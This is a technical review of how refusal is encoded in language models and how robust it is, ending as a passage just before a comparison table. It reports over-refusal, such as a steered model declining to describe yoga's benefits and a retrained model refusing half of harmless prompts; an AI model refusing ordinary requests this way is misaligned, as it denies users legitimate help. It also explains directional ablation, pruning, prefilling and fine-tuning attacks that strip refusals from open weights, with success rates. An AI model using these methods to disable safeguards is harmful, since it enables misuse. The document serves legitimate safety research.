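# Which training choices keep a language model's refusals intact when its internals are disturbed

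## How refusal works inside a model and how its robustness is measured

A chat model refuses when it declines to carry out a request. In safety research, the request is usually one that someone considers harmful, such as a request for weapon-making instructions or a fake news story. Developers train models to refuse, mostly in the last stages of development. Someone who uses a hosted model over the internet sees only the input and output text. With an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters (weights) anyone may download, the user can also read and change the computation between input and output. Since 2024, researchers have known that quite simple changes to this computation can switch off refusal while leaving most of the model's other abilities intact. They have since begun to ask whether some training methods produce refusals that survive such changes better than others. Understanding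 their results requires a little linear algebra and a fair amount of caution about how refusals are counted.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The transformer, the design behind nearly all chat models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network (the MLP) that processes each token on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a change and adds it on:

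x̃ = x + attention(x and the tokens before it)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Because layers only add to the stream, what one layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

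### How training produces refusals

Pretraining on a large body of text gives a model that can continue a document. Supervised fine-tuning turns it into an assistant: developers train it on pairs of prompts and responses, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the stage, with the same next-token objective as before. For a prompt p and a response made of tokens y₁, y₂, … the loss is

−Σₜ log P(yₜ | p, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

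If p is a harmful request and the response begins "I can't help with that", lowering this loss makes those words more likely after similar requests. The opening words seem to matter most. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) traces the internal signature of refusal in one small model to training on the first token of its refusals.

Preference training usually comes next. Its common form is direct preference optimization, where each training example has two answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), this contrast teaches a model which categories of request to refuse. Some developers add a last stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass an automatic check.

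A safety dataset can be a very small part of a model's fine-tuning and preference data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the recipe of OLMo 3, a family of models with openly published training data, using 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and then 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, a dataset in the recipe's safety category, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs, or about 0.5% and 1.5%. Fine-tuning as a whole still greatly reduces unsafe answers. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 at each training stage on the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, and the fine-tuned Instruct version to 3.0%. Preference training then raised the rate, and it was 3.9% in the final model, after reinforcement learning.

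A model trained on these examples may learn to associate refusal with something other than harm. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) mixed ordinary instructions into its safety data because short requests would otherwise have appeared almost only with refusals, and a model could then learn to refuse short requests. The Index team had a related problem when it trained a model on refusals written by people. The model assigned low probability to that wording, and training it to produce the wording inflated its refusal rate. Training on refusals the model had generated itself did not inflate the rate.

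### What open weights expose

A company that hosts a model can add other protections, such as input filters, rate limits, monitoring and revocable access (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *INSEP*). These don't protect a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the weights has unlimited time and can work on the network directly, so the only safeguards left are those that training put into the weights. Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026), in *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, point out that this is a harder test of refusal than ordinary jailbreaks, because the adversary no longer has to search for a prompt that works.

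### The refusal direction and three disturbances

Take a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, run the model on both, and record the activations at one place in the network. Write m₊ for the mean activation on the harmful prompts and m₋ for the mean on the harmless ones. The difference

d = m₊ − m₋

is the refusal direction, and r = d/‖d‖ is the same direction scaled to length one. For any activation x, the dot product r·x measures how far x extends along r.

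Directional ablation deletes that part and keeps the rest:

x' = x − r(r·x)

Afterwards r·x' = 0 for every prompt. Permanently editing the weights so that no component adds anything along r to the stream has exactly the same effect, because the stream then never contains anything along r. Researchers and hobbyists call this weight edit "abliteration".

Steering adds a chosen vector v, multiplied by a strength a:

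x' = x + a·v

With v = d and a positive a, it pushes the model towards refusing. A negative a pushes it away.

Weight noise leaves the activations alone and shakes the parameters θ:

θ' = θ + σε

Here ε is a vector of random numbers with mean zero, and σ sets their size. The noise is not targeted at refusal or any other behaviour, so unlike the other two, it measures how much random disturbance the trained weights can tolerate before the model stops refusing.

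An example in two dimensions shows why ablation can be effective. Suppose the mean activation is (7, 1) on harmful prompts and (4, −3) on harmless ones. The difference between them is d = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector along it is r = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful mean extends 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 units along r, and the harmless mean extends 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0 units. Ablation removes the component along r, which moves the harmful mean to (4, −3), the same point as the harmless mean.

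| Activation | Before | Part along r | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (7, 1) | 5 | (7, 1) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3) |
| Harmless | (4, −3) | 0 | (4, −3) |

Both activations are now (4, −3), so later layers cannot treat them differently. If the model answered the harmless prompt before, it will now answer the harmful one too. Steering instead adds d to the harmless activation, which gives (7, 1) and may make the model refuse a harmless question. Real activations have thousands of dimensions instead of two, so after ablation the harmful prompt's activation still differs from the harmless one's in subject, language and everything else not represented along r.

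### The founding experiment

Computing d does not show that a network uses it to decide whether to refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), using one difference-of-means vector for each model. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the vector's direction throughout the network lowered refusal rates and led to unsafe answers. Adding the vector while the models processed 100 harmless instructions made them refuse those too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

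The two tests are more persuasive together than deletion alone. Refusals could also vanish after a deletion because the model was damaged in a general way, but damage can't easily explain why adding the same vector brought refusals back on demand. The edited models' benchmark scores also suggest little general damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) moved by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, and the team noted that its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to what models refuse.

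The Qwen and Yi models had learned to refuse by fine-tuning, and the Gemma and Llama models by preference optimization. Both groups lost their refusals, so preference optimization as developers practised it before mid-2024 did not prevent the loss.

The attack's success rate depended on the test conditions. On 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, the edited Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6% when the test included the model's default system prompt, a standing instruction with explicit safety guidelines, and with 79.9% when it did not. For Qwen 7B, the two figures were 79.2% and 74.8%. Tests that included the system prompt would therefore, on their own, make Llama 2's refusals look much more robust than Qwen's.

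Arditi and colleagues called their paper an existence proof and did not claim to have found the best direction. They left open whether the direction represents refusal or a related concept such as "harm" or "danger". *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding such directions still raises refusal in newer models, strongly in Llama and less so in Gemma. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) finds that in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, refusal depends partly on the written reasoning as well as on the activations. Many models also use several directions.

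### The affine correction

In the example above, the harmless mean had no component along r, but this need not be true in a real network. If both means shift by 10 units along r, the harmless mean becomes (10, 5) and the harmful mean (13, 9). The difference d is still (3, 4), and the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart as well as before. However, ablation now sends both means to (4, −3), ten units from where harmless activations normally lie. The network may never have processed an activation like that, so its behavior there is unpredictable.

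Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, traced the trouble to an unstated assumption, that zero along r means "no refusal". They replaced zero with the harmless mean:

x' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·m₋) + a·d

The first two terms perform the ablation. The third adds back the component along the direction that a harmless prompt normally has, and the last sets the degree of refusal, with a = 0 for the harmless level and a = 1 for the harmful one. In the shifted example, a = 0 takes (13, 9) to (4, −3) + 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (10, 5), the harmless mean. Adding a constant term like this to a linear function makes it affine, which explains the word "affine" in the paper's title.

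Across ten models, this gave more predictable control than steering alone. Steering shifts the activation from wherever the prompt put it, so the same amount may leave a harmless request unrefused but a harmful one refused. The correction helped most clearly in an RWKV v5 model, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Plain ablation made it print fragments of digits and punctuation, while the corrected version produced fluent text. Thirteen transformers had tolerated plain ablation, so the correction is not always necessary, and even with it the control was imperfect. When training methods are compared, if one happens to move the harmless mean far from zero along r, ablation will hurt that model more, and the resulting failure to give harmful answers could be mistaken for robust refusal.

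### Counting refusals

The simplest measure is residual refusal, the share of harmful requests that the model still refuses after the disturbance. Attack success rate is the share that it carries out. The two do not add up to 100% when some replies are evasive, off the subject or gibberish, and so count as neither refusal nor help. Classifying these replies differently can change a study's result.

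Many studies detect refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The RWKV model's string of digits contains no such phrase, so it counts as a successful attack. A harm classifier, a model trained to recognise dangerous text, marks the same reply as safe. When a model's output is broken in this way, keyword matching overstates the attack's success, while a harm classifier makes defences look stronger than they are.

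The second error is more troublesome for research on training, because a training method that wrecks a model will lower its harm score. Brugere and colleagues found this among published defences. One defended version of Gemma 2 2B scored 0.007 on a harm scale from 0 to 1, close to perfect, but only 17% of its replies directly addressed the request. They therefore report coherence (the share of replies that are well-formed text) and directness (the share that answer the question) alongside harm. Capability tests alone would not have been enough, because a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, does not directly reveal repetition loops or evasions in longer replies.

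A widely used score hides the same distinction on purpose. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to know how much a reply would help a wrongdoer, and defined

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An incoherent reply earns 0, exactly like a refusal. That is sensible if the question is what an attacker gains. If the question is whether refusal survived, a score of 0 leaves open whether the model declined or fell apart.

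Several groups now check whether replies are coherent before scoring them. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) counts an ablation as successful only when the model no longer refuses and its reply still makes sense. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) treats a reply as degenerate if a single token makes up more than 40% of it. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), Khan, Channawar and colleagues steered models towards refusal and filtered out about 24% of the outputs at one layer.

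Over-refusal, the refusing of harmless requests, needs a count of its own, since a model that refuses everything has perfect residual refusal. Merchan and colleagues combine the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, R_harm and R_safe, in two ways:

selectivity gap = R_harm − R_safe

balanced accuracy = ½(R_harm + 1 − R_safe)

A model that refuses everything has a gap of 0 between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, and a balanced accuracy of 50%. In one study, the starting model, a small Llama, refused 98.2% of harmful prompts and 7.8% of harmless ones before any attack, a gap of 90.4 points. One retrained version still refused 93.0% of the harmful prompts but also refused 52.8% of the harmless ones, a gap of 40.2 points. Neither metric measures the quality of the answers to harmless prompts. Some studies multiply harm, behaviour and capability into a single composite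 score.

### Why keyword lists and judges disagree

Detectors give different results even on fluent replies, partly because they test for different things. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared eight detectors on the same outputs, and the measured success rate of ablating the refusal direction ranged from 66% to 97%. A keyword list only checks whether a stock phrase appears. The HarmBench classifier looks for an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour, while Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, looks for unsafe text. When a Llama model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear, Llama Guard flagged it for violence, but the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody and did not flag it. For models that show their reasoning, evaluators must also choose which parts of the output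 to score. Latif and colleagues score the reasoning and the final answer separately, because a model can write out the harmful help in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer.

Keyword lists miss polite or indirect refusals, and the list that Khan and colleagues used caught only 57.5% of refusals. Keyword lists can also count compliant answers as refusals if they contain "never" or "is not", which are both on the standard list of 37 phrases. Souly and colleagues compared keyword matching with human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 1,361 replies to jailbreak prompts. Keyword matching overstated the jailbreaks' success by 0.48 on average, and its ranking of the jailbreak methods correlated negatively with the human ranking (rank correlation −0.39).

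Language models used as judges do better on ordinary text, but an attack can produce replies unlike any in the judge's training data. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges performed close to chance on replies to attacked prompts. The study's human annotators labelled only replies that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample is skewed towards hard cases.

Which detector errs can depend on the model being tested, which matters when comparing training methods. Brugere and colleagues ran a keyword list and a judge on 500 harmful prompts for each of two defended versions of the same small Llama model, then read every reply on which the two disagreed. The first version produced 54 disagreements. The judge was wrong in 41 of them, including 37 where it labelled harmful help as a refusal. One of those replies was a step-by-step guide to stealing a neighbour's Christmas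 decorations. The second version produced 180 disagreements, and in 163 of them the keyword list had missed an evasion in which the model claimed not to understand the request. The researchers pressed the model on all 163, and it never produced anything harmful. Relying on the judge alone would have made the first version look safer than it was, and relying on keywords alone would have counted the second version's evasions as successful attacks.

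## Where refusal is represented and how many directions it uses

Directional ablation removes a single direction from an activation space with thousands of dimensions. This would have little effect if refusal depended on the whole space, so its success suggests that refusal depends on something small. Researchers have looked for it in the directions of the residual stream, the layers and components, the weights, and the opening words of the answer. If refusal depends on one direction, training might spread it over several, and if it depends on the opening words, training might teach the model to refuse later in the answer too. Because a signal in one part of the model doesn't prove that refusal depends on that part, researchers also have to change it and check whether refusal changes.

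### Cones of refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues calculated their direction as a difference of mean activations. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used gradient descent to search for vectors that make the model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when ablated, with a penalty for changing the answers to harmless prompts. In ablation tests, these vectors worked about as well as the difference of means and had fewer side effects. The drop in TruthfulQA score was 40% smaller on average.

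The team then searched for whole regions of such vectors. Take N perpendicular unit vectors b₁ … b_N. The cone they span contains every sum

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with each λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

A refusal cone leaves out negative values because they would push away from refusal. Every direction in the cone should control refusal, which the team checked by sampling 256 directions from each candidate. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, though more of the sampled directions failed as the dimension rose. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones, possibly because their activations are longer vectors (5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model, 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one).

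The different directions in a cone could still reflect one mechanism. Perpendicular directions don't overlap at the layer where they are measured, but later layers can mix them, and ablating one did weaken the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

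Several directions nearly met this standard and still controlled refusal, each less strongly than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together kept raising attack success, and ablating four or more raised it above the level reached by ablating the single difference-of-means direction. Ablating several difference-of-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain, so the improvement did not come just from removing more directions.

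Every direction in a cone is enough, on its own, to switch off many refusals, so finding five directions instead of one doesn't show that refusal is more robust. The extra directions give an attacker more choices without giving the model a backup that would keep refusal working after another direction was removed.

### Why one dimension can control many

A model can represent refusal in many dimensions even if its decision to refuse depends on one number. Suppose later layers add two coordinates of the activation, and the model refuses if the total is above 4. Harmless prompts sit at (0, 0) and harmful ones at (3, 3), a total of 6. Adding 5 units along either axis to a harmless prompt raises its total to 5, so the model refuses. Ablating either axis from a harmful prompt lowers its total to 3, so the model complies. Any direction between the two axes also works, so the refusal cone is two-dimensional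 even though only the total determines whether the model refuses.

With the threshold lowered to 2, steering along either axis still produces refusal. Ablating one axis leaves a total of 3, so the model still refuses. Ablating the diagonal, which contains both axes equally, leaves 0, so the model stops refusing. Directions that seem interchangeable under steering can therefore have different effects when ablated.

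Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, found much the same pattern in real models. They computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, questions with missing information and requests for things a language model can't do. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

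Steering along the different directions had similar effects on refusal rates. The team used 200 prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. On Gemma, steering along any of the 11 directions raised both rates to between 92% and 100%. Rates that close to 100% would hide most differences between directions, but the team reports the same trade-off between the two rates at weaker strengths, with the non-safety directions taking effect more gradually. The one exception on Qwen 7B was a direction taken from incomplete requests, which left both rates about where they began. The wording of the refusals varied more. For instance, a direction taken from requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that it is not a person.

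Ablation gave very different results, measured here as the share of previously refused harmful prompts that the model stopped refusing:

| Model | Directions from one kind of refusal | Direction from all 11 kinds mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% to 14.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% to 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.9% to 73.5% | 87.1% |

The low figures should be read with some caution. A general safety direction changed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals in this test, although Arditi and colleagues had disabled refusal in Gemma models with one harm-based vector. Joad and colleagues also report that the safety direction specifically suppresses safety refusals and leaves 30% to 50% of other refusals in place. These results are hard to reconcile, and the mixed direction's success is the firmer finding.

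To explain this, the team used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A small set of features was active across all 11 kinds of refusal, and many others were specific to particular subjects or styles. Each direction contains part of the shared set, much as each axis in the example contributes to the total.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that can reliably induce and suppress it, beyond which extra dimensions add little. Safety refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B needed only one dimension, and several directions computed in different ways each worked. This is compatible with cones, because the size of a cone describes how many directions work, while steering dimensionality describes how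 many are needed at once. The studies differ on the effect of deleting extra directions, which helped somewhat in Gemma 2 2B but made little difference in these two models.

The same study also tested models instructed to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Even intervening on five dimensions could not control these refusals. Llama kept refusing, and Qwen's replies became incoherent. Ablating the safety directions also had little effect on the refusals. By contrast, an instruction to decline only harmful requests gave no protection against ablation.

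This hints that refusal can resist ablation when it depends on a general ability, such as following instructions, that an attacker can't remove without damaging the model. The evidence is thin, with two models and 50 prompts per condition. The researchers also computed the directions for general refusal from contrasting answers but those for safety refusal from contrasting prompts, which may explain part of the difference. They tested only finished models, so the experiment could not show whether safety training can produce refusals that resist ablation in this way.

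### Recognising harm and refusing

The difference of means compares harmful prompts that a model refuses with harmless prompts that it answers, so it mixes the harmfulness of the request with the coming refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two using harmful prompts that models answered and harmless prompts that they refused. At the end of the user's instruction, the activations for these prompts resembled those for other prompts of the same kind, harmful or harmless. By the end of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, they resembled those for other prompts that got the same response, an answer or a refusal.

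Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse, so a refusal test can't distinguish them. The team therefore appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is causal evidence that the refusal direction mainly represents the refusal itself, and it partly answers a question Arditi and colleagues had left open, which was what their direction represents.

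A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful after it loses its refusals. The harmfulness signal survived fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests. A detector built on this signal caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreak prompts on a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. But anyone running a downloaded model can leave the detector out, so in open-weight models the signal helps only if training makes the model's own behaviour depend on it.

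In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to tie the refusal direction to the harmfulness direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were most similar in the middle layers and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. Jailbreak prompts exploited this separation in different ways. A persona prompt suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, a reworded request did the opposite, and a request disguised as code suppressed both. With the first two prompts, both signals returned strongly while the model was writing its harmful answer, but too late to change the outcome.

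Their training method penalises a harmful prompt whose activations do not point far enough along both directions. With p_harm and p_ref as the two cosine similarities and m as the required minimum, the penalty is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

A matching training term discourages both signals on harmless prompts, and similar terms apply during the answer. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The training also included ordinary refusal examples, so the coupling may not explain the whole gain. All the attacks were prompts, and the researchers excluded attackers who edit weights. Coupling could make refusal either more or less robust to ablation. It might let the harm signal trigger refusal by another route, or it might align the two signals so closely that deleting one direction removes both.

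### Components and architectures

A part of the network can carry information about harm without influencing refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* shows this in Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model. Where a transformer uses attention to draw on earlier tokens, a state-space model keeps information from them in a running state that it updates at each step. One internal quantity, which sets how much each token changes the state, separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But holding this quantity constant did not change refusals.

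Steering gave better control when the direction was estimated from a layer's fresh output, before the layer adds it to the residual stream. Steering towards refusal along this direction cut a jailbreak's success rate from 98% to 6%, whether the steering was applied to the fresh output or to the stream. With a direction estimated from the stream, the measured rate was 100% and the text was degenerate. The result therefore depended on where the direction was estimated rather than where it was applied. Estimating from fresh output can't be a general requirement, since Arditi and colleagues took their directions from the stream and used them successfully on 13 transformers.

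The larger question was whether refusal is concentrated because of attention, in which case a different architecture might protect it. The researchers took the refusal direction of a Llama transformer, rotated it into the activation space of other models and removed it there. The percentages are attack success rates, and the random direction is a control:

| Model and site | Before | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
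|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba (state-space) | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 (recurrent) | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2 (hybrid), state-space part | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2 (hybrid), attention part | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, the direction taken from the other model disabled as many refusals as the model's own direction (41.5%). A rotation preserves the distances and angles in a space, so this result is good evidence that the two models represent refusal in a similar way. The evidence is weaker for RWKV-6, where even the random direction disabled many refusals. On this evidence, replacing attention does not by itself make refusal hard to ablate.

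### Models that reason before they answer

In an ordinary chat model, the choice between refusing and complying has to be made as the answer begins, but a reasoning model writes a chain of thought first. To measure how much refusals depend on that text, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi sampled up to five chains for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers for each chain (*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, 2026 version). In all four models, answers varied much less when they followed the same chain, so the reasoning helped determine whether the model refused.

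To find where in the chain of thought each model's decision formed, the team took prompts for which the chain clearly determined the result and regenerated the rest of the text from successive points. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. For one request, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 over 15 runs each. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose training included reasoning about safety policies, the outcome formed gradually over the chain.

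If refusal depends on many written steps, one ablation should be less effective. It worked less reliably on the four reasoning models than on ordinary chat models, but it still increased harmful compliance in all four. It also typically reduced their performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. The comparison can't show which training choice helped, because GPT-OSS-20B differs from the imitating models in both size and training.

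### Safety-critical weights

Earlier work looked for where refusal is concentrated in a model's weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight of the Llama 2 chat models contributed to refusals and how much to ordinary tasks. Removing the weights that mattered mostly for refusals, under 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%.

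The team had to exclude generally useful weights from those it removed. When it removed the weights most important for refusal without doing so, accuracy fell to about 35%, because many of those weights also serve other purposes. In an equivalent test on the ranks of the weight matrices (the separate directions along which a matrix writes its output), fewer than 100 of 4,096, about 2.5%, were critical for safety. The study detected refusals by stock phrases, so some of the rise in attack success may come from broken text that lacked those phrases.

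Deleting the weights responsible for safety works because there are few of them, but Wei and colleagues found that freezing them largely failed to protect safety during later fine-tuning. With the smallest fine-tuning set, freezing about two-thirds of the weights reduced attack success from 53% to 23%, but with the largest set, attack success fell only from 94% to 89%. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning builds new routes around the frozen weights.

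Their experiments also suggest that classifiers alone can't reliably locate refusal. More than half of the attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer, distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But removing the most accurate heads disabled refusal less effectively than removing the selected weights. As with Falcon-Mamba's internal quantity, how well a component could be used to detect harm was a poor guide to its role in refusal.

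### The first words of the answer

Later in 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave another account of why fine-tuning removes safety so easily. They compared chat models with the pretrained models they came from, token by token, along harmful answers. For the chat model's next-token probabilities P and the pretrained model's Q, they measured the divergence

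D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)]

which is 0 when the two agree. In Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B it was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Safety training had mostly changed how an answer starts.

Starting a reply with a refusal can be enough to make a model look safe. Llama 2's chat model began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When researchers started the pretrained Llama's answers with a short apology and refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to 1.0%, without any safety training. Both models had already learned in pretraining what usually follows such words.

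Shallow training leaves a model vulnerable to prefilling, where someone else supplies the start of its answer. The success rate of attacks on the chat models rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied harmful text got longer. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the first tokens most, and a few training steps raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 from 1.5% to 87.9%. Qi and colleagues attribute the weakness to the training examples, which almost never show a refusal after a harmful beginning.

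Adding such examples extended the difference from the pretrained model further into the answer and improved resistance to prefilling, altered sampling and adversarial suffixes (strings that an optimiser appends to a prompt). In a separate experiment, limiting changes to the first tokens' probabilities made safety last longer under fine-tuning. Both results support the idea that this depth matters, at least for these attacks.

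Ablation is a harder test because it acts on every token of the answer, including the later ones where a model with deeper safety training could still refuse. The refusal direction is also closely linked to the answer's opening words. Arditi and colleagues could estimate whether a model would refuse from the probability of its first answer token alone, and Labunets traced the direction in one small model to training on that token. Training on later tokens might make refusal depend less on this direction, or it might teach the model to use the same direction repeatedly.

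*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as aligned mainly in their first tokens, and it makes use of this by training a model to write an assessment of the request and a decision before it answers. The difference from the model without this training then spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades in the answer. It covers a longer stretch of text than before but is still concentrated near the start.

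### Self-repair

Everything so far concerns what a deletion removes. Later layers may also make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer while a model recalled facts, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then measured this for single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token. If nothing compensates, deleting the head lowers the score by that amount, so they defined

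self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and deleting it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, across model families and sizes, but the repair was incomplete. It also varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model uses it. Removing one contribution usually makes the stream smaller in magnitude, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Another part came from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components wrote.

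If self-repair applies to refusal, deleting one head or layer will often do little, and testing components one at a time will underestimate what each contributes. Self-repair offers less protection against directional ablation, which removes the refusal direction from every component's output. If a later layer restores refusal along the same direction, the ablation removes that too. Only a repair along a different direction could survive, but when Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other grew weaker.

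Models may have some backup refusal features. Joad and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found refusal features that stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier ones. In most of the released chat models described here, such backups were too weak to prevent ablation from disabling many refusals. Developers might strengthen them through latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations while it learns to refuse.

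## Comparisons of released open model families

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues disabled many refusals in all five model families they tried by removing a direction from the models' activations. Developers have since replaced most of those models, and the creator of a newer editing method reports that removing a direction is "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. If so, some developers may already train models in a way that protects refusal, perhaps unintentionally. Comparing old and new releases could help show how.

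Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested the claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same developer. The models in four of the pairs (Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small) have 22 to 32 billion parameters. The fifth pair is smaller, with Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 4B. Across the five pairs, the newer model came out 9 to 23 months after the older one.

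Every model went through the same procedure. An automated search tried a fixed number of versions of an edit and kept the one that left the fewest refusals, provided it barely shifted the model's first-token probabilities on harmless prompts. Young then gave the edited model 972 harmful prompts not used in the search and used WildGuard, a classifier that labels refusals, to count how many the model still refused.

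Three of the edits remove directions from the weights: the difference of means, a refined version of it that spares more of the model's harmless behaviour, or several directions together. The optimised edit assumes no direction at all. It changes the weights so that components respond to harmful prompts much as they respond to harmless ones. The figures below are the percentages of harmful prompts refused:

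| Model | Unedited | Difference of means | Refined direction | Several directions | Optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8 | 47.4 | 3.9 | 42.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 73.8 | 45.2 | 65.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.3 | 90.1 | 40.4 | 67.8 | 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83.2 | 33.5 | 3.6 | 27.3 | 13.3 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 84.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 41.7 | 10.8 |
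| Mistral Small (2024) | 55.7 | 32.8 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6 | 28.5 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1 | 20.6 | 13.8 | 12.2 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 88.5 | 54.6 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 18.9 |

If the claim were generally true, the newer model of each pair would keep more refusal after the direction-based edits, and the optimised edit would lose less of its effect. The changes from the older to the newer model, in percentage points, are less regular:

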